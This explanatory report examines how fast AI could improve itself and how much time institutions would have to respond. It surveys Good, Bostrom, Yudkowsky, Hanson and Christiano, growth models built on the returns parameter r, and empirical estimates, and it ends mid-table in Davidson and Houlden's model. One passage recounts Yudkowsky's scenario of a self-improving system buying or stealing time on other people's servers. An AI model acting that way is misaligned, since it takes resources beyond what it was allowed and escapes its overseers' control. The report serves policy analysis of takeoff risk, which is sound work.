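# How fast AI could improve itself: the time left for humans to respond, and computing power versus new ideas

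## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems contribute to building more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. The term covers partial help, such as writing some of the code for the next model, as well as AI systems doing all the work. Partial self-improvement is already under way. How fast the process could run is much less certain, and it matters chiefly because legislators, regulators, company boards and voters all need time to act. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated that if AI systems took over all AI research, and no other bottleneck appeared, a year of progress at today's pace could take about five weeks. If that happened, which decisions could people still make in time?

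A company can decide in an afternoon to hold back a model, and a cabinet can meet within a day or two, but many other decisions take an amount of time that nobody can do much to shorten. Greater intelligence cannot bring an election forward from the date a constitution sets, as Marina Favaro and Jack Clark point out in *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The verification regimes behind arms treaties took decades to build. At a steady pace of one year's progress every five weeks, a calendar year would hold about ten years of progress, and a bill that spent two years in a legislature would come into force about twenty years' worth of progress after its drafters began. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that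 even annual assessments of AI will come too slowly to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

### From Good's argument to today's agents

The argument for such a loop dates from the early 1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine with the potential of a small lizard. For far more money they could build one equal to a human baby, and for slightly more, one equal to a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, by which he meant far faster than ever before in any science.

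Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument the form people still quote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

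This argument includes no timescale. A machine that needed twenty years to design its successor would satisfy every premise. Good's guess at a date, in the 1962 essay, was 1978. The 1965 version also starts from a machine already far beyond any human designer, whereas the current loop started well below that level, with people doing nearly everything.

Anthropic's account of its own work describes AI doing a growing share of the coding. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand, and then they began to paste in short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they had coding agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves, which wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026 agents also ran code and handed hours of work to other agents, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged.

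One turn of the loop now goes roughly like this. A researcher picks a question, for instance whether some change to the training procedure makes a model learn faster. Agents write the code, launch the experiment, deal with crashes and report what came out. People decide which results to trust and which changes should go into the next large training run. The model that comes out of that run then takes over from its predecessor as the agent that writes the code. Anthropic describes the people as still ahead in judgement, above all in choosing goals, and gives the name "closing the loop" to a future stage in which agents build and train models themselves. (The company keeps the term "recursive self-improvement" for that last stage, a narrower use than the one here.)

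This general kind of feedback is not new, since better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. AI may differ, according to Chan and colleagues, in the share of the work that AI systems would contribute to the next generation. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives an example that shows why the share matters. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only slightly sooner. If Google's products did most of its employees' work, the same improvement would save nearly 10% of their time. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions.

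Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" has picked up several meanings. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about an "intelligence explosion" argument, which holds that AI systems doing nearly all research and development would speed up technological progress in general, including in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, also uses the term broadly, for something like a century of technological progress in a decade. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress itself, which compresses years of advances into months or less. This report adopts that last meaning. A software intelligence explosion is the case in which better software alone drives the acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. AI could advance rapidly inside a few companies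 while medicine and manufacturing, held back by slow experiments and supply chains, continued at near their present pace. That would be an intelligence explosion in this report's sense but not in the broader ones.

### What goes into AI progress

Progress in AI draws on computing capacity (compute), algorithms, data and researchers. Compute has three uses. Training compute produces the final model. Experimental compute tests ideas before a company uses them in a large training run. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or for the company's own research. The same chips can often do any of these jobs, so a company that gives more to one has less for the others. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into ability. Data is the material a model learns from. It used to be mostly text from the internet, but now includes a model's own attempts at mathematics and coding problems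 whose answers a computer can check.

With enough automation, inference compute becomes a way of getting more researchers, so the two are no longer separate inputs. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about ten times in either direction. They divide the number of tokens (fragments of words) OpenAI can generate in a day, on the order of 10 trillion, by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced on a set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. They assume that systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's. The number of researchers is also a poor guide to output, since so many would duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips to run their experiments.

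Researchers can compare better algorithms with more chips using a common unit, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency rises as the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. If last year's methods needed 100 units of training compute to reach a certain test score and this year's need 50, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. If the developer also increased its training compute from 100 units to 300, its effective compute rose from 100 to 300 × 2 = 600, with last year's efficiency set at 1. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with last year's methods on 600 units. More chips contributed a factor of three to this sixfold gain, and better algorithms contributed a factor of two.

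The multiplication is valid only if the new method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, and some methods do not. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains when training compute is high and relatively small ones when it is low. With scale-dependent innovations like this, how much credit goes to chips and how much to ideas depends on the scale at which one measures it.

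More efficient training lets a developer make a more capable system with the same chips, while more efficient inference, which means running a trained model, lets the developer run more copies of a system it already has. Either gain would strengthen an automated research workforce, but it is unclear how many extra copies a given rise in capability is worth.

### Takeoff speed and response time

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three speeds by what people could do during the takeoff. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, long enough for people to adapt and respond. A moderate takeoff takes months or years, which would give people some chance to respond but too little time to be confident that they had responded well. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, and Bostrom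 writes that in this case "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." The outcome would then depend on preparations already in place.

These bands are conventions, and they leave gaps. A takeoff of several weeks, for example, fits none of them. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord count months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow, so a six-month takeoff is fast on their scheme and moderate on Bostrom's. A pace of one year's progress every five weeks doesn't translate directly into either scheme, because it is the rate at one moment. The length of a takeoff also depends on how long that rate lasts and how far AI has to go.

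Sarma (2017) cautions in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that takeoff speed refers to change in the intelligence of AI systems, and that the changes people perceive in the world may follow a different timetable. Sarma also argues that a fast takeoff would be less disruptive than a slow one if designers had got the first systems' goals right, which is a very large assumption. The distinction between change in AI and change in the world is still useful, because an institution may have to act while AI is changing quickly inside a few companies and daily life looks much as it did the year before.

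Whether it can do so depends on its response time, the time it needs to notice a change, decide what to do and act on the decision. Noticing can be hard because companies use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without any outsider seeing it. Existing reporting laws either cover internal use inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Sarma and colleagues think companies are best placed to track the automation of their own research, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

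Deciding requires someone with authority and some agreement on what would justify action. Anthropic notes that for a joint pause, AI developers would have to agree on what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, while each had a strong incentive to quietly continue development.

Someone must then carry out the decision, and much of that work is physical. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to recipients one at a time. The mismatch is smaller in computer security, where attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI systems, though slow organisations would still hold the defenders back.

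A government that took one month to notice a change, two to decide what to do and three to act would need half a year in all. In that time AI would make half a year of progress at today's pace, or what now takes five years if the pace were ten times as fast. A government can shorten the decision by agreeing beforehand on a plan and on what would trigger it. Forethought argues more generally that an intelligence explosion would require decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them, with little room for extended deliberation or trial and error.

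### Hardware and software routes

How much time institutions have to respond depends heavily on which inputs the growth needs. On the hardware route, AI systems help design better chips or produce more of them. Turning those designs into gains requires factories, data centres and power lines, and manufacturing and construction typically take years. They also leave signs that anyone can look for, such as building sites, grid connections and shipments of equipment, so a regulator who missed the research might still notice the construction.

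On the software route, AI systems find better algorithms, data or ways of organising research, and the company puts the improved system back to work on chips it already has. Chan and colleagues describe this redeployment as almost immediate. That holds for many improvements, but a large new model still has to be trained, and the longest training runs can take three months or more. Developers may avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run. Little of this activity is visible from outside the company. Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose, so even an inspector who found the chips could not tell from their presence what they were being used for.

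How fast AI could improve itself depends partly on how much computing power it takes to find new ideas, and this is the main uncertainty. Finding a better algorithm takes experiments, and experiments require compute. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, then Chan and colleagues think the limited data available suggest that software alone could not sustain an explosion. Progress would depend on new chips, and institutions would have years to respond while the facilities were built. If researchers, human or artificial, can instead learn what they need from small experiments, AI could improve several times faster than it does now in existing data centres, and outside observers who tracked only buildings and power capacity would not detect the change.

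## Arguments from principle about speed, hardware and insight

Good's argument had no timescale, and for about fifty years there was no automated research to measure in order to estimate one. Writers reasoned instead from equations, evolution and the history of technology. They disagreed most about how far a system could improve while running on existing chips. Researchers still disagree about this, though events have tested some of the early assumptions.

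### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system), and R is recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance doubles the rate of improvement. Bostrom expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, first because success attracts money and people, then because the system does much of the work itself. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, recalcitrance might be low at that point, for instance if a single missing insight arrived when everything else was ready. Bostrom therefore thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

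Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that the formula has no units, and shows how much depends on the missing quantities. Suppose effort is O = aI + b, where aI comes from the system and b from outside researchers. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises linearly with intelligence, as R = cI + d, then O/R approaches a/c as I grows, and the growth of intelligence becomes linear. This could happen if a system makes the easy improvements first and must then search longer for each new one. Benthall writes that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, which is a little unfair, since the reading guide lists several routes to greater intelligence on which Bostrom expects diminishing returns. For AI algorithms, however, Bostrom says only that recalcitrance is hard to judge.

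Even Benthall's exponential case is not an intelligence explosion as this report uses the term. With constant recalcitrance, the percentage growth rate gradually falls towards a/R. Years of progress would be compressed into months only if recalcitrance fell as the system improved, or if effort grew faster than intelligence.

The shape of the curve also depends on how intelligence is measured. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a faster computer is twice as smart because it computes twice as many square roots, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a fixed number of days further ahead. If computer speed doubles at a steady rate, intelligence grows exponentially on the first scale and linearly on the second. Recent models avoid this problem by tracking the computational efficiency of AI systems, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence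 Explosions*. They therefore model growth in the quantity of AI labour but not growth in intelligence.

Benthall also tried to determine how hard it would be for an AI to improve at one central task, prediction. A predictor can calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better prior beliefs or gather better data. But calculations can at best be perfectly accurate, hardware limits their speed, a system has no intelligent way to improve its prior beliefs without evidence, and data comes from the outside world. Benthall concludes that algorithmic changes alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. However, these limits restrict growth only when a system gets near them, and Benthall does not estimate how far away they are. If present methods waste 99.9% of their computing power, a thousandfold gain is possible before a system reaches the limits.

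### Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats self-improvement as an investment and asks how much a mind's thinking improves when the mind works on improving it. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor. In Enrico Fermi's pile in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied at 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

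Speed therefore depends on both the multiplier and the wait before reinvestment. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour, which compounds to about 6,300-fold over the year. So an AI system seeking the fastest growth would rewrite its own code, or move onto existing servers, long before it waited for a chip factory.

Yudkowsky's evidence that the multiplier could be large comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly, but evolution from early hominids to humans took some five million years, so Yudkowsky infers that most of the difference lies in better algorithms, meaning how the brain processes information. Each stage of improvement does not seem to have taken ten times as long as the one before. The brain also uses roughly 20%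 of the body's energy. When a more efficient design appeared, selection could have shrunk the brain to save energy, but brains grew, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky argues that if natural selection, which has no foresight, could make steady gains this way, a designer that became more capable with every gain should improve much faster.

A sceptic can instead attribute the gap between people and chimpanzees largely to accumulated knowledge. No single human brain could put a person on the Moon. People did it because there are many of them and because language lets them build up knowledge. A species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once, so if most of the gap came from crossing that threshold, an AI system cannot get the same gain by crossing it again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed it, since they cannot copy a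 skill from one head to another or duplicate their best scientists, and that other thresholds remain, such as rewriting one's own code.

The brain comparison counts against the view that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. But it doesn't show how fast AI would improve, and Yudkowsky concedes that it reveals very little about the size of the returns. His range for the period before superintelligence ran from seconds to years. For policy, he singled out the stage at which events would move too fast for governments, which take weeks or months to react.

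### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson had already made the opposing case in 2008, in blog posts later collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He imagined a company called UberTool that used its tools to improve its tools and planned to keep the improvements to itself until it could dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

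The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help a team build better ones, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of the project's funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools need, beyond a few key insights, "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users, which no small team can supply.

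Yudkowsky answered that the key factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. A mouse saves an engineer some time but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, whereas a better AI researcher does the next round of research itself. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that tools improving tools is not enough, but weaker evidence about systems that do the research, and current AI has moved some way towards that. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

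Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether one project could pull away from the rest. Hanson expected information leaks and shared standards to keep competitors close together, and a few crucial design choices to drive them apart. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky contrasted chimpanzees, which never received the genetic improvements that hominids made and fell further behind, with China, which was growing at about 8% a year against Australia's 3% and catching up by importing knowledge that others had produced. AI has so far looked more like China's case. According to a May 2026 estimate cited by Chan and colleagues, openly released models were four months behind the best closed ones. But if the leader's pace rose tenfold, a four-month lead would amount to more than three years of progress at today's pace.

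Hanson's gradual picture still implied rapid change. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that machine intelligence would shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a month and a year.

### What Christiano meant by "slow"

*Takeoff speeds*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), defines a slow takeoff in terms of economic growth, so the dispute can be checked against economic data. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. At growth of 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

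Christiano mainly argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will normally make the worse version first. An AI system slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would already transform the world, producing economic growth and military capabilities almost as great. Growth would reach 20% and then 50% a year before it reached 100%, and Christiano thinks years would probably pass between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI.

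The research group AI Impacts compared a general form of this pattern with estimates of past world output. It looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC. This gives Christiano some support, though estimates of ancient output are rough and the record contains few doublings. His argument is also weaker where a small difference in quality makes a large difference in effect. In Fermi's pile, the reaction levelled off when the multiplier was just below one and kept growing when it was just above. Similarly, a slightly worse AI researcher might be much less useful for self-improvement if its gains died out and its successor's did not.

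*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple model to show how abrupt a slow takeoff could feel. In the model, AI can do anything people do, total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. Human output stays at 100 in the table.

| End of year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
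| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and would more than double if the table included ordinary growth in human output. This takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition, yet the first two years look fairly ordinary. If legislators began drafting a bill at the end of year 3, after a year of 20% growth, and passed it two years later, the economy would by then be three times as large as the one they had studied. World output is also a late warning sign, because companies use their newest systems internally first.

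### Compute and human insight

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips, and thought AI had always been mostly about software. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on learning by trial and error, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that 70 years of research had shown that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a wide margin. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs that relied on human knowledge of the game.

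Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. The available compute hardly changes during a single research project, so researchers get ahead by building in what they know about the problem. A few years later, compute is far more plentiful, and a general method that can use it outperforms their work.

If Sutton is right, automated researchers in a software intelligence explosion would be working under the conditions in which human researchers made their least durable progress. Such an explosion by definition holds the stock of chips roughly fixed, so they would lack the growth in compute that Sutton credits for the success of general methods.

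The reply is that nobody could have used the extra compute without new ideas. Search and learning are ideas, and people had to find versions of them that kept improving as compute grew. The transformer, whose advantage grows with training compute, is one such version. A laboratory running the network designs of 2010 in today's data centres would probably get far less out of the hardware. Sutton's examples therefore show what kind of idea tends to succeed, but not how much of the progress came from ideas and how much from chips. Automated researchers might find more methods of this kind that make better use of existing chips, but they might also miss some whose benefits appear only at a scale those chips cannot reach.

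### Hardware overhang and the size of an AI workforce

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing chips that a new algorithm could use immediately. It lets progress in software have a sudden effect, because the slow part, making and installing the chips, is already done. In the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2013, a system buys or steals time on other people's servers while improving itself. Yudkowsky also doubted that a first system needing enormous amounts of hardware would improve slowly enough to be safe, because the more hardware a poor algorithm runs on, the more its owner gains from a better one.

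Readers discussing *Superintelligence 6* objected that an overhang is a one-off gain and that developers would probably have used it up already. They expected that by the time a system reached human level, it would have read most of the internet and would be running on as much hardware as its makers could usefully buy. They were right about reading, since developers train models on internet text from the start. Chips could still provide a gain, because a company with many customers keeps a large stock of them running finished models and could switch them to research.

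The estimate by Chan and colleagues of the AI workforce that OpenAI could run gives an idea of the size of this reserve:

10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

The number of tokens per researcher-day is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands employed by the leading companies.

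The estimate is based on running costs like today's. If an AI system as good as an expert researcher cost 100 times as much to run, the central figure would fall to 200,000. AI researchers would still outnumber a company's 5,000 human researchers unless running costs were at least 4,000 times higher, or 400 times higher at the bottom of the range. The estimate also assumes that all the inference compute goes to research, with none left for paying customers. The token figure is what models produced in a working day's run, which may be less than they would need to match a good researcher's day of work.

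More efficient software would enlarge the automated research workforce without any new chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that, under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

It is unclear how much more a workforce of millions would discover. Yudkowsky gives the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against the world over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and strong young players advised them. Together they played far better than any could have alone, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky blames the inefficiency of human groups and expects machines to work together better because they could share their thoughts directly. But some of the difficulty comes from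 the work itself. Yudkowsky observes that Intel, the chipmaker, has not hired twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, presumably because many of the discoveries it needs depend on earlier ones.

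## Growth models of AI research done entirely by AI

Economists have a standard equation for cases like Intel's, in which adding researchers increases progress less than proportionally. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity growth across a whole economy, and most numerical estimates of how fast AI could improve itself start from it. When the equation is applied to AI research done entirely by AI, the outcome depends on one number, r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

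### From the equation to r

Chan and colleagues write the equation as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, which one can measure by how little compute a given task needs, and E is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by A gives the pace of progress as a growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, a fixed workforce's pace of progress falls by about a quarter each time software quality doubles.

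A field staffed by people therefore slows down unless it keeps hiring. To hold the pace steady, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of software quality. Software quality then grows λ/β times as fast as labour. This ratio, r, is called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

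Full automation removes the need to hire. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software amounts to a larger workforce, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (that is, r is above 1), the growth rate rises as software improves. For example, when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, doubling software quality doubles the workforce, which raises the growth rate by about 50%, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which cuts the rate by about a quarter. The growth rate ends up 15% higher, so the next doubling arrives sooner. If β were 0.8, the growth rate would end up 13% lower. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and software grows exponentially.

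The equation E = kA is exact if A measures how efficiently a model runs. If A measures training efficiency, the equation holds only if doubling effective compute makes each AI researcher worth two of its predecessors. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable", and nearly all the data on r are about training efficiency.

### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) made similar comparisons for various industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity was falling in every case. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

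That finding shows only that β is above zero, which does not rule out an intelligence explosion. If chip density doubled every two years for four decades, it doubled 20 times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, which puts r for chips at nearly 5. Progress in chips held steady rather than exploding because chips were not doing the research, so companies had to hire people to supply the extra effort.

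For software, the best record of output comes from computer chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied the open-source chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024, measuring how much less computation later versions needed to play as well as earlier ones. They estimate r at 0.83, below the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

The data on inputs are much worse. For chess, one could count only the people working on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count grows far faster, which gives a lower r. Neither count includes ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields or the growing amount of compute available for experiments. Adding a measure of research effort should at least make the equation fit the data better, but Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure does.

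Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared recent software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. In their model, this means r is above 1, and AI systems able to automate all AI research could produce far more advanced successors within months, without additional chips. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence from Erdil and colleagues as compatible with an intelligence explosion but not conclusive.

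Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill, who published *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* with the research group Epoch AI in 2025. Ho and Whitfill measured output using existing estimates of efficiency gains in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, and research labour using a count from a database of scientific publications. They describe this count as the number of papers in each field, while Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of different authors. Either way, the reasoning is that if twice as many people publish on language models, roughly twice as many are probably working on them. An author count treats a student with one paper like a full-time researcher, whereas a paper count gives more weight to people who publish more. Both miss staff at AI companies who publish nothing,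 and researchers in other fields whose ideas language models use. If the field is defined too broadly, both also include people who contributed nothing to it.

Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, not a year-by-year record like the one for chess, so they had to assume that progress was steady. They combined the data with deliberately vague starting assumptions about the exponents. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

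Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, comes closer to measuring the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, which determines the size of an AI workforce. He pooled one estimate of growth in this efficiency with three estimates for training efficiency, then divided the result by the growth of staff at AI companies. This gives an r of 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07. The interval is wide because the estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten across sources, and r was above 1 in only 56% of his simulations.

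| Source | What improved | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

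Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1. The estimates also overlap in data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Eth and Davidson drew heavily on earlier work by the group that studied chess, and Ho and Whitfill used that group's statistical method.

### Why rising compute may inflate the estimates

During the years these estimates cover, researchers had more chips for experiments every year, and some of the methods they found help only at large scale. Attributing all the progress to researchers will therefore give an estimate that is too high for a world in which the stock of chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues accept that this biases r upward.

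The online post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates in round numbers that algorithms improved three- to fourfold a year while research labour doubled and hardware grew fourfold. At 3.5 times a year, software doubles 1.8 times for each doubling of labour. Nobody knows how much of this progress came from labour and how much from hardware. If it all came from labour, r is 1.8, but if hardware caused half of the doublings, r is 0.9 and there is no explosion.

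Ho and Whitfill tried to include compute directly, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and training efficiency about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based largely on the company's research budget. These figures give an r of about 0.96, even with both inputs growing. If compute then stopped growing, every estimate of r would fall by a factor of three under their simplest formula, to below 1. Whether that formula describes AI research depends on how far research effort can replace compute, which is disputed.

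Other omissions make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the main training run and leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or giving it better tools. Counting systems might also undervalue the more capable ones, if many mediocre researchers cannot do what one excellent researcher can. These omissions could matter as much as the bias from compute, so it is unknown whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

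### Ten times the pace in seventeen months

The claim that a year of progress could take five weeks is a direct application of the equation. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. A tenfold pace requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

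4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doubling | Length (months) | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 18.7 |
| Infinitely many | – | 18.8 |

The bottom row follows from the same sum. As the number of doublings n grows, 0.76^n approaches zero and the total approaches 4.5/0.24, or about 19 months. In the equation, software quality becomes infinite at that point, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. This can't happen in reality, so the equation must have stopped being accurate by then.

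So the model gives its headline result less than two months before it breaks down. This is not an accident of the numbers. Whenever r is above 1, the equation implies that

pace at time t = starting pace / (1 − t/T)

where T is the date of the singularity. The pace is therefore twice its starting value when half the time to T has passed, and ten times when 90% has passed, whatever the values of λ and β. Any forecast of a tenfold pace from this equation comes from the last tenth of its life.

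The forecast still has some value. Nine doublings would improve software about 500-fold, which may be well within physical limits. The speed is harder to believe, because the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while the longest training runs now take three months or more. The equation has no term for the time a training run or an experiment needs. If such delays slow progress, they would do so before month 17.

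The 17-month figure also depends on the separate values of λ and β, which the data determine much less precisely than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas crowding would make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill regard exponents above 1 as unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either λ or β alone. If λ is 0.6, a more usual value, and r stays the same, the pace takes about 37 months to rise tenfold. On the other hand, the example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers begin work.

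The shape of the curve may matter more to a government than the exact date. In the 17-month version, the pace takes nine and a half months to double, then less than eight more to reach ten times its starting value. A government that waited for the doubling and then needed six months to respond would finish less than two months before the pace reached the tenfold level.

### A model with a ceiling

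Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden removed the singularity by adding a limit to how good software can get. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) presents their model, which begins on the day a company deploys AI that can do all its research. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips then stays fixed. The model calculates one doubling of software at a time, and each takes

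previous doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p is the number of times the pace doubles when the amount of parallel research labour doubles. It includes an allowance for the fixed supply of compute for experiments. After every doubling the model also lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden had to estimate four inputs, and ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

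| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
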